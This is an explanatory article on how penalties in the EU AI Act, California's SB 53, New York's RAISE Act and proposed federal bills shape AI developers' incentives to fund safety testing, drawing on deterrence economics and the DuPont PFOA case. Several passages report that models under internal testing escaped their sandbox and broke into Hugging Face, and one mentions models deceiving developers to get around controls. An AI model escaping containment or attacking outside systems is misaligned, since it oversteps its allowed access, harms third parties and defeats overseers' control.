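# How fines and liability affect whether AI developers invest in safety testing

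## Safety testing and the penalties AI laws attach to neglecting it

Safety testing of artificial intelligence (AI) examines whether a model can do dangerous things, how it behaves, and whether its safeguards work. A model is a trained program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and testing takes place both before and after its release. The companies that build the most capable models do most of this testing themselves and bear the expense and the delay. When they test too little, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Governments can discourage inadequate testing with fines and with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused.

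The European Union, California and New York now have laws that punish some failures by developers of advanced models. For a comparable lapse by the same large company, the maximum penalty in the European Union can be several hundred times the maximum in California. Some developers that train equally powerful models face no penalty under the two state laws, because they have too little revenue.

### What testing involves

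A model's abilities come from training on very large amounts of data, and a developer cannot determine them from the model's design. The main way to learn what a model can do is to test it. Testers usually start with a list of dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, breaking into computer systems, or acting against the developer's instructions, and build tests for each. The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known expert answers. More informative tests give the model a practical task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and let it work for hours. Some studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine, because the danger depends on how much the model adds to what people could already do.

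The result of a safety test depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task at the first attempt but succeed at the fiftieth, or after the testers give it better tools or remove its trained habit of refusing. A weak test therefore tends to give a reassuring result. Two developers can both truthfully report that they tested for weapons knowledge, even if one spent two days and the other two months. This makes neglect hard to define in law, because the usual failure is probably a weak test rather than a missing one.

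Testing safeguards is separate from testing for dangerous abilities. A developer that finds a dangerous ability will often release the model anyway, with filters and monitoring to keep users away from that ability. Specialists then try to get past these safeguards. This testing continues after release because users find new ways around the safeguards and the developer keeps modifying the model.

Legislators have written parts of this practice into law. The text of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. It must also cover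 risks from the company's own internal use of its models. In Europe, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises the rules, providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" have to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. (A general-purpose AI model is the EU's term for one that can do many different tasks and go into many products; "systemic risk" marks out the most capable class.)

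Testing can also cause harm if the developer doesn't contain it properly. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

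### What it costs, and why a company may do too little

Developers publish the results of their tests far more often than the cost, so outsiders can only roughly estimate the spending. Some of it goes to staff, because testing for biological or cyber dangers requires experts in those fields, who are scarce and well paid. Some goes to computing, because the tests include long practical tasks, repeated many times with different tools and settings. These run on the same chips that the company could otherwise use to train its next model or serve its customers.

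Delay is probably the largest cost of safety testing for a company with large sales. A hypothetical developer with sales of €20 billion a year makes about €385 million in sales a week. If a new model would raise sales by 5 percent, each week of delay would cost the company about €19 million in sales, and four weeks would cost €77 million, in addition to what it pays testers. Some testing can run alongside other preparations for release without delaying it. But a bad result leads to more work on safeguards and another round of tests, so a developer that tests seriously also risks a much longer wait.

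The basic reason to expect too little testing is that a developer weighs the cost of testing against its own losses from an accident, which are only part of the total. Suppose a round of tests costs €20 million and lowers the chance of a €10 billion accident by one percentage point. The tests prevent €100 million of expected harm, five times what they cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the accident's cost, its own expected saving is €10 million, and on purely financial grounds it should skip the tests. These numbers are invented, and the true ones are very uncertain, but the same gap arises whenever outsiders would bear enough of the harm.

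Competition further discourages safety testing, since a developer that delays a release by a month to test may lose customers to one that does not. Customers also find it hard to reward good testing, because they mostly cannot see how hard a developer looked for dangers, even when they can see how well its model writes code.

Developers also have reasons to test that don't depend on these penalties. They have reputations and large customers to lose, many of their staff care about the risks, and ordinary liability law already applies to them. In the findings that open SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The case for penalties therefore rests on the additional testing that companies would not fund out of self-interest.

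### Kinds of penalty

The EU's fines on model developers are administrative fines, which a regulator imposes by its own decision and the company can then challenge in court. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

American laws more often use civil penalties, which a court orders a company to pay the state after a government lawyer sues. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can bring that suit. An attorney general has to win or settle a case before the company owes any money, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine itself and leave the company to appeal.

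Damages compensate the victim for a loss. Under negligence, the victim must show that the company failed to take the care the law requires; under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Courts, mainly American ones, can add punitive damages beyond the victim's loss to punish and deter. Both kinds of damages require harm, so a developer that skips a test and causes no harm may owe a fine or civil penalty for the breach, but no damages.

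Another penalty is an order to change, restrict or withdraw a model. Even without a payment, an order could easily cost a company that depends on one flagship product more than a fine would. According to Wilson Sonsini, the EU can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases. The penalty sections of the Californian and New York laws include only monetary penalties.

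### The EU AI Act: two articles that are easy to confuse

The EU's AI Act has separate penalty rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a product built around a trained model, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model can fall under both sets of rules.

If the provider of a general-purpose model neglects safety testing, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 of the EU AI Act. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover (total sales revenue) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover of up to €500 million. Article 101 does not lower this amount for small companies, so a start-up with €10 million in annual turnover could be fined one and a half times that turnover.

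The Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Besides breaches of the Act's substantive rules, the article covers refusing a request for documents, supplying misleading information, failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested, and denying it access to the model for an evaluation. The same maximum fine applies to all of these, so a developer with poor tests cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and the principle of proportionality. A small firm may therefore be fined less in practice, but the article does not guarantee it.

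The Commission could enforce these duties with fines only from 2 August 2026, although the duties had applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers of investigation only if those fail to resolve a case. The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Because the law is built around products for sale, it is poorly suited to accidents inside a laboratory, like the one in July.

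*Article 99* covers AI systems, and national authorities, not the Commission, do most of the enforcing. It has three tiers, each with a fixed sum as well as a percentage:

- up to 7 percent of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, a short list of banned uses such as certain kinds of social scoring;
- up to 3 percent or €15 million for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and on telling users that they are dealing with AI;
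- up to 1 percent or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

The AI Act limits fines for neglected model testing to 3 percent, not the 7 percent that news coverage often quotes as the Act's penalty. Part of the middle tier of fines cannot be applied yet, because the amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI built into certain regulated products, to August 2028.

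For large companies, the maximum fine in each tier is the higher of the two figures, as in Article 101. For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), Article 99 sets the maximum at the lower figure in every tier. An SME with a turnover of €10 million can therefore be fined at most 3 percent of turnover, or €300,000, in the middle tier, instead of €15 million. Since July 2026 the lower figure has also applied to small mid-caps, an EU category for companies that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 staff, though only in the 3 percent and 1 percent tiers. A small mid-cap that engages in a prohibited practice still faces the higher figure.

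Where the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, a literal reading sets it at zero for a company with no turnover. A court might well reject that reading, because Article 99 also requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In any case, member states can also use warnings and other non-monetary measures.

The AI Act's definition of an SME can cover rich companies as well as tiny start-ups. The Act takes the definition from a 2003 Commission Recommendation, which requires an SME to have fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in annual turnover or no more than €43 million in total assets. An AI lab with 150 employees, no sales and €3 billion from investors is far over the asset limit but meets the turnover limit, so on its own figures it is an SME. The definition of a small mid-cap works in the same way, with higher limits.

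Ownership can affect whether a lab qualifies. The Recommendation counts the staff and accounts of a parent company that controls the lab as well as the lab's own. It also adds a proportionate share of the staff and accounts of many investors that hold 25 percent or more, with exceptions for some venture capital and institutional investors. A subsidiary of a technology giant would therefore not qualify, though an independent lab with a spread of financial backers probably would.

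Article 101, which covers model testing, does not limit fines to the lower of two amounts. The same lab could be fined up to €15 million under it, which is half a percent of the money it has raised.

### California and New York

SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are now very similar. Both apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Both also single out "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

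California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), sets a civil penalty for large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation, scaled to severity. The penalty applies if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to follow its framework. New York sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, on the same four grounds. The version of the statute in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can incur these penalties as of December 2026. New York will also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts.

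Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to run a particular test. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that this leaves unclear how much testing is enough to comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, says the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers' strongest duty is therefore to follow their own frameworks. A company that promises a month of tests for weapons knowledge and runs only a week has broken the law, but it probably would not have if it had promised a week. The penalty may therefore reward modest promises, although publishing a thinner framework than competitors also has disadvantages for a company.

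According to the Assembly committee, amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The amendments followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill also by State Senator Scott Wiener.

New York also reduced the penalties in its law after the governor had signed it. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the original signing to 19 December 2025 and the signing of the negotiated amendment to 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment also replaced a definition of large developers based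 on computing power with the $500 million revenue threshold. This change has received less attention than the lower penalties but matters more for some companies, because a lab that spends billions on computing before it sells anything could have counted as a large developer under the old definition but does not under the new one.

Developers below the revenue line still have duties. In California a frontier developer of any size must:

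- publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- refrain from silencing or retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a danger or a breach.

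The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also imposes the first three, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. But the penalty clause in each statute applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical incident breaks the law but owes no civil penalty under it.

Other legal remedies only partly fill that gap. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue a developer of any size, and a court can issue an injunction and award legal fees. Both laws leave other legal duties in place, so someone injured by a model can still bring an ordinary claim for damages. New York's act, however, bars private lawsuits based on a breach of the act itself.

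### After the July break-in

The Hugging Face incident was the first prominent test of SB 53, and the law did not apply. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the incident fell below the reporting threshold. That position is consistent with the statute's definitions. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a realised catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that hurts nobody and causes far less than $1 billion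 in damage will usually fit none of these. A late amendment to the bill had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm.

OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 53, asked the state on 21 August 2026 to strengthen it. According to Constantin, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development. It described the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. In describing the request, Constantin does not mention the size of the penalties.

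California does not appear to have made the change, which was requested ten days before the legislative session ended. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. OpenAI supported both. A larger package followed on 30 September. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises its measures on workplaces, health care, deepfakes and gene synthesis, and mentions no amendment to SB 53. The next scheduled occasion for revising SB 53 is a report due by 1 January 2027, in which California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

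In Congress the most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House with three colleagues. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a breach that lasts 100 days could cost a developer $100 million. SB 53's wording refers only to the violation and gives no daily rate. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's activities in an emergency. According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill would base its coverage on spending on AI research and development. It would therefore cover rich labs without revenue, which both state laws leave unpenalised.

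The FRONTIER Act was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists eleven AI bills that House committees had approved, none of which had reached the floor by 17 September. At least some of these posed no threat to developers. For example, the House Science Committee Republicans recorded a 29 to 0 vote for a bill on voluntary guidelines for preparing government data.

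Senators were working on their own versions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care) and let the federal government block unsafe models. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. No federal law penalizing neglected safety testing seems to have passed by December 2026. If one does, it may replace the state penalties rather than add to them, since the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

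### The maximum penalty for four invented developers

The table below applies these rules to four hypothetical companies. Each is assumed to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, to offer it in the EU and New York, and to have no parent company or large shareholder whose figures would count. The training assumption is generous for the smallest company, and a start-up that has not trained such a model falls outside the two state laws.

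| Invented developer | EU, neglected model testing (Article 101) | EU, AI-system duties (Article 99, 3% tier) | EU, prohibited practice (Article 99, 7% tier) | California, per violation | New York from January 2027, per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab: 5,000 staff, €20 billion turnover | €600 million | €600 million | €1.4 billion | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Well-funded lab: 150 staff, no turnover, €3 billion in assets | €15 million | €0 on a literal reading | €0 on a literal reading | None | None |
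| Small mid-cap: 500 staff, €100 million turnover | €15 million | €3 million | €35 million | None | None |
| Small start-up: 40 staff, €10 million turnover | €15 million | €300,000 | €700,000 | None | None |

California's maximum penalty for one violation is about half an hour of the large lab's revenue, and a small fraction of the €19 million that a week's delay cost the lab in the earlier example. The European maximum for neglected testing is about eleven days of its revenue. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for the well-funded lab and the small start-up, although the lab has €3 billion in assets and the start-up could not pay €15 million out of a full year's revenue.

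## Working out when a penalty makes testing worth its cost

A developer that cares only about profit will test a model when testing costs less than the losses it expects to avoid. A legislator can check this with rough numbers before choosing a maximum fine. The developer tests if

T + D < P + L + R

where each letter stands for an amount of money:

- T is the cost of the tests themselves.
- D is the cost of delay, meaning the profit lost while the model waits. This is somewhat less than the lost sales, because some costs disappear along with the sales.
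- P is the fall in the expected penalty. An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it, and P is the difference between that product for a developer that skips the tests and for one that runs them.
- L is the fall in expected damages. Expected damages are the chance of an accident, multiplied by the chance that a court holds the developer liable, multiplied by the award.
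- R is the fall in the expected loss of reputation, such as customers, staff and investors who leave.

Only the amount by which testing reduces a developer's penalties counts towards making testing worth its cost. If a developer would pay the same penalty whether or not it tested, the penalty gives it no reason to test.

Suppose that testing costs $20 million, the delay costs another $80 million, and a developer that tests properly never pays a penalty. Leaving aside damages and reputation for now, a $300 million fine makes testing worthwhile only if a developer that skips it has more than a one-in-three chance of paying the fine. At 40 percent, the expected penalty is $120 million and the developer is better off testing, but at 25 percent it is only $75 million and the developer is better off skipping the tests. A single $1 million penalty is never enough, because a developer certain to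 pay it would still save $99 million by not testing.

A $1 million penalty can still be enough to enforce duties that cost little to meet. If a transparency report costs $50,000 to write, a developer saves money on average by writing it when the chance of a $1 million penalty for leaving it out exceeds 5 percent. California's maximum may therefore get documents published while having almost no effect on how much testing goes into them.

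Expected damages and harm to reputation reduce the penalty needed. If testing saves the developer $70 million in damages and lost business, the expected fine has to cover only the remaining $30 million of the cost of testing, so a 10 percent chance of a $300 million fine is just enough to break even. Mistakes by the regulator raise the penalty needed. Without those savings, if a developer that tests well still faces a 10 percent chance of the fine because the regulator might wrongly judge its tests inadequate, the chance for one that skips testing must exceed 43 percent.

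The way a court counts violations could matter more than the amount per violation. At $1 million each, a developer certain to be caught would have to expect more than 100 violations before testing was worth its cost, and one with a one-third chance of being caught would have to expect more than 300. Under New York's scale, 35 violations would be enough if enforcement were certain and every violation after the first counted as a repeat. In California, the total would probably depend on how many promises, statements or models a court treated as separate. The proposed FRONTIER Act has a daily penalty, so a single long breach could be enough.

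### DuPont's calculation in 1984

Outsiders rarely see the numbers a company had when it decided whether to pay for safety. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed them for the chemical company DuPont from internal documents that came out in litigation. DuPont used a toxic chemical, PFOA, to make Teflon. In 1984 it learned that PFOA had reached drinking water in communities near its plant. Executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but build an incinerator to reduce the pollution, or continue as before. They chose to continue without an incinerator and doubled production.

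The incinerator would have cost DuPont $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total at 1984 values. The pollution did an estimated $369 million of harm, a deliberately low figure that counted only six diseases among 70,000 local people. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements and related costs, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted those payments at 9.8 percent a year, the return on safe government debt in 1984, which made them worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. The incinerator therefore made financial sense only if DuPont thought the chance of having to pay was above 19 percent.

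Most of the loss of deterrence came from delay. If the same $1.1 billion had been payable at once, a less than 2 percent chance of paying it would have been enough to justify the incinerator. The effect is weaker over the few years that a regulatory case might last, but still large. A $300 million fine payable in five years is worth about $149 million today to a developer that discounts future money at 15 percent a year. In the earlier example, the chance of paying would have to exceed 67 percent, instead of 33 percent, for testing to be worth its cost.

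The study cannot establish how likely DuPont's executives thought they were to be caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives' estimate was probably below 19 percent, because the company paid only after four unlikely events, including the arrival of an unusually well-prepared lawyer and a change in West Virginia law. But multiplying the chances of those four events understates the overall chance of being caught, because DuPont might have been caught in other ways. The 19 percent threshold doesn't depend on this argument.

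### How large the penalty should be

The inequality gives the smallest penalty that changes a developer's decision. It doesn't show whether the change is worthwhile, since some tests cost more than the harm they prevent.

Gary Becker analysed both questions together in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which dates from 1968. In his model, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and severity of punishment, exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. The government chooses the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment to minimise the sum of the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishment to society. Fines cost society very little because someone else receives the money the offender pays, whereas investigators and courts use up real resources.

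If offenders care only about the average outcome, a 50 percent chance of a $200 million fine deters them exactly as much as a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion fine. The second costs the government less because it needs far fewer investigations. Becker concluded that in this case the government should make the chance of conviction very small and the fine very large.

Raising the fine to make up for rare enforcement might appeal to a government with few people who can judge a test for biological weapons knowledge. But it is of little use if the law caps fines at a low level or the company has limited assets, because the government then cannot collect a large enough fine. Becker also noted that many judges believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in his model implies that offenders like taking risks.

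The standard formula for the penalty is the harm divided by the chance that the offender will have to pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) gave the rule its best-known modern defence in *Punitive Damages*, though versions of it go back to the eighteenth century. If neglect causes $50 million of harm and the offender has a 10 percent chance of paying, the penalty should be $500 million, which makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. In a lawsuit, $50 million of that would compensate the victims and the other $450 million would be punitive damages.

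The formula can give a penalty too low to make the developer test. In the running example, the developer saves $100 million by skipping the tests, so with a 10 percent chance of paying, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make it run them. If the tests would prevent $50 million of harm, the formula gives a penalty of $500 million and the developer skips them. On the economic view that is the right outcome, because the tests cost twice as much as the harm they would prevent. If they would prevent $400 million of harm, the formula gives $4 billion and the developer tests. A regulator that bases the penalty on the harm doesn't have to decide separately which tests are worth running, but it does have to estimate the harm, and for a new kind of AI accident that estimate could be very poor.

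In *Deterrence and Damages* (1999), the law professor Richard Craswell argued that this multiplication is almost never necessary. In most legal systems, worse conduct is more likely to be punished, which itself gives companies a reason to behave better. The simple formula leaves this out because it assumes that the chance of punishment stays the same however a company behaves.

For example, suppose tests reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5 percent to 4 percent, which is worth $10 million to society. If a court would hold the developer liable for a quarter of accidents whether or not it ran the tests, testing reduces its expected damages by only $2.5 million. Multiplying damages by four raises that to $10 million. But if the chance of liability after an accident is 25 percent for a developer that skipped the tests and 5 percent for one that ran them, testing reduces expected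 damages by $10.5 million without a multiplier. Multiplying damages by four would then make the developer's incentive to test about four times too strong.

So a regulator needs to know how much the chance of punishment differs between good and bad testers, as well as how often it catches anyone. Few laws use either figure to set penalties. American competition law triples damages for every defendant, as Craswell points out, and the EU's AI Act does not list the chance of escaping detection among the factors for setting fines on model developers.

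American courts generally award punitive damages only for morally reprehensible or intentional conduct. Calandrillo (2012) finds no economic justification for this requirement, and argues that a merely careless company should pay extra if it has escaped liability before, while a company should not pay an enormous sum just because its conduct was offensive. According to Sharkey's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (2013), however, the US Supreme Court has all but rejected deterrence as the rationale for these damages in favour of retribution, although states keep some freedom to set their own goals. An AI developer that hid alarming test results might therefore face multiplied damages, but one that ran weak tests in good faith probably would not, however unlikely it had been to get caught.

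### Basing the penalty on harm or on the money saved

A regulator can base the penalty on the harm the neglect caused other people or on what the company gained. A company that neglects testing gains the $100 million it would have spent on tests and lost to delay. The regulator could estimate much of that amount from the company's accounts and sales forecasts.

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) showed in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that penalties based on gain can fail to deter if courts underestimate the gain even slightly. If an act brings an offender $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, the offender still profits by $50 and will go ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm can be wrong by a wide margin and still exceed $1,000. They illustrated this with a million hypothetical people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to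 $100. Errors of up to $1 in measuring gain and harm reduced social welfare by 32 percent when penalties were based on gain, but by less than 1 percent when they were based on harm. With harm-based penalties, even errors of up to $25 in measuring harm reduced welfare by only 4 percent.

The comparison is closer for AI than in this illustration. An estimate of the harm from a rare AI accident could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, a much larger error than any in the illustration. The weakness of gain-based penalties also has an easy remedy: charging a multiple of the estimated gain. If the regulator charges twice its estimate, the penalty works unless the estimate is less than half the true gain. The regulator must still divide by the chance that the developer will have to pay, as with harm-based penalties. American racketeering law already allows fines of up to twice the gross profits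 of an offence, and a federal environmental statute sets penalties at no less than the economic value of delaying compliance, which is close to what a developer gains by skipping tests.

A penalty above what the company gains by skipping a test forces it to run the test even when the test prevents very little harm. This drawback matters less where lawmakers have already decided that a particular test is worth requiring. In those cases, setting the minimum penalty at a multiple of the company's savings is probably more practical, because the regulator is much more likely to estimate correctly the cost of a month's testing than the cost of an accident that has never happened.

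### Punishing the neglect or waiting for the harm

Fines and civil penalties usually punish the neglect itself, while developers owe damages only if harm occurs. Suppose that skipping a round of tests raises the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, which adds $100 million of expected harm. A regulator that catches half of all such lapses could fine the developer $200 million for each one it catches. Courts that always hold the developer liable could instead make it pay $10 billion after an accident. Under either system, testing saves the developer $100 million in fines or damages on average.

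The two penalties require different knowledge, however. To penalize inadequate testing, a regulator has to define adequate testing and estimate the danger in advance. If the developer is instead liable for the harm, it makes those judgments itself, and it usually knows more about its model than a regulator does. But a court must then trace the harm to the model, perhaps years later, and the developer must be able to pay $10 billion. A penalty for inadequate testing is far smaller and can be imposed before anyone is injured. It also applies when a developer neglects its tests but no harm occurs, which is the usual outcome in this example.

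### Strict liability and negligence

Where harm does lead to liability, the result depends on whether the developer must pay for every accident or only for those in which it was careless. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a developer choosing among four levels of testing. Testing costs include the cost of delay. The last four columns show the developer's total cost, which is its testing costs plus its expected damages. Under a negligence rule, the court treats the third level as sufficient care.

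| Level of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Strict liability, always held liable | Negligence, always held liable if careless | Strict liability, 40% chance | Negligence, 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Light | 30 | 120 | 150 | 150 | 78 | 78 |
| Sufficient | 60 | 70 | 130 | 60 | 88 | 60 |
| Heavy | 120 | 50 | 170 | 120 | 140 | 120 |

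With perfect enforcement, strict liability and negligence both lead the developer to choose the third level of testing, which is best for society because it has the lowest sum of testing cost and harm. Under strict liability, the developer compares each extra dollar of testing with the damages it saves. Under negligence, the developer's cost falls from $150 million to $60 million once it meets the legal standard, because it then owes nothing even if an accident happens.

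That sudden drop makes negligence more reliable than strict liability when enforcement is incomplete. If the developer expects to pay for only 40 percent of the accidents it is liable for, it chooses light testing under strict liability but meets the standard under negligence. In this example, the chance of paying must exceed 60 percent for strict liability to produce sufficient testing, but needs to be only 30 percent for negligence. If courts make a careless developer pay only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, the drop is smaller and the required chance under negligence rises.

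The negligence analysis assumes that the developer knows what the standard requires. Craswell explains that when the standard is clear and courts make no mistakes, a penalty only has to be large enough to make complying worthwhile. Raising it further changes nothing, since anyone can avoid it by complying. When the standard is vague, even a careful developer might have to pay, so every increase in the penalty pushes it to do more, possibly too much. The standard for testing advanced models is still vague, although SB 53 holds large developers to their own published frameworks.

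### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that a company is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $100 million. Shapira and Zingales call this a common assumption for companies whose shareholders spread their money over many investments. It is less suitable for a founder with most of their wealth in one AI lab. A founder who fears ruin will pay for tests that are unprofitable according to the inequality, so a smaller penalty is enough to make them test. A lab that expects to fail unless its next model succeeds may instead gamble, because it has little left to lose. For such a lab, raising the chance of punishment should work better than raising the fine.

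A company's decision also depends on how likely it thinks it is to pay the fine. If the true chance of a $300 million fine is 40 percent, the expected penalty is $120 million, which would justify $100 million of tests. But if executives think the chance is 20 percent, they calculate an expected penalty of $60 million and skip the tests. Overestimating the chance leads to more testing. A new law has no enforcement record from which to estimate the true chance, so the first few cases may strongly affect what developers believe.

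Fines also have less effect when the people who make a company's decisions pay little of them. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing a model by June gains from skipping a month of tests, and may have left before any penalty arrives. By the time DuPont's pollution became news, everyone who had been involved in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Personal liability for managers could offset this problem. A safety lead who would be blamed for an accident has the opposite incentive, and may ask for more tests than the company's finances justify. Fines are also less effective when information gets lost on its way to senior managers. The memo from DuPont's 1984 meeting left out important facts about PFOA and recorded a consensus that low exposure was not a health hazard.

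Finally, AI developers have motives other than profit, and these could make a fine much more or less effective. If a lab's leaders care enough about safety to spend $60 million of the $100 million cost of testing without any threat, a $300 million fine has to cover only the other $40 million, so a chance of just over 13 percent of having to pay it is enough. But some leaders may care about reaching a new level of capability before their rivals, apart from the money. If they value a month's lead at $200 million on top of the lost profit, the full cost of testing rises to $300 million, and the same fine would not persuade them even if they were certain to pay it.

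## Estimating the chance that neglected testing is discovered and punished

A $300 million fine makes $100 million of testing worthwhile only if a developer that skips the tests has more than a one-in-three chance of paying it. The maximum fine is set by law, but the chance of paying has to be estimated, because a regulator knows how many breaches it has punished but not how many it has missed.

Companies fix prices in secret, so competition economists have spent decades estimating the chance that price-fixing is discovered and punished. Their methods are useful for studying neglected AI testing, but most of their numbers don't apply to it.

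### Estimates from price-fixing cartels

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high instead of competing. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated the chance of detection from how long discovered cartels had lasted. If the authorities catch 20 percent of active cartels each year and cartels end in no other way, the average cartel lasts five years, compared with twenty years if they catch 5 percent. A longer average life among convicted cartels therefore suggests a lower chance of detection.

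Bryant and Eckard fitted a statistical model of this kind to American convictions and estimated the chance to be at most 13 to 17 percent a year. Combe, Monnier and Legal's *Cartels* (2008) repeated the analysis with European convictions and got almost the same result.

Ormosi (2014) used a different method, capture–recapture, which comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches 100, marks them, puts them back and later catches another 100. If 20 of the second catch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500 fish. Ormosi treated convicted companies like marked fish, since they return to the market and the authorities may catch them in a second cartel. *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) describes this work and adds a Spanish estimate based on the duration method.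 It also reports an objection from Park and colleagues (2018), who pointed out that companies move in and out of cartels between captures, which Ormosi's model does not allow for. Park and colleagues estimated the chance of punishment instead, because some companies the authorities catch pay nothing.

| Study | Cases | Method | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184 US convictions, 1961–88 | Duration | 13–17% |
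| Combe and colleagues | 86 European Commission convictions, 1969–2007 | Duration | About 13% |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | Cartels detected in Spain, 2011–18 | Duration | 10.7% |
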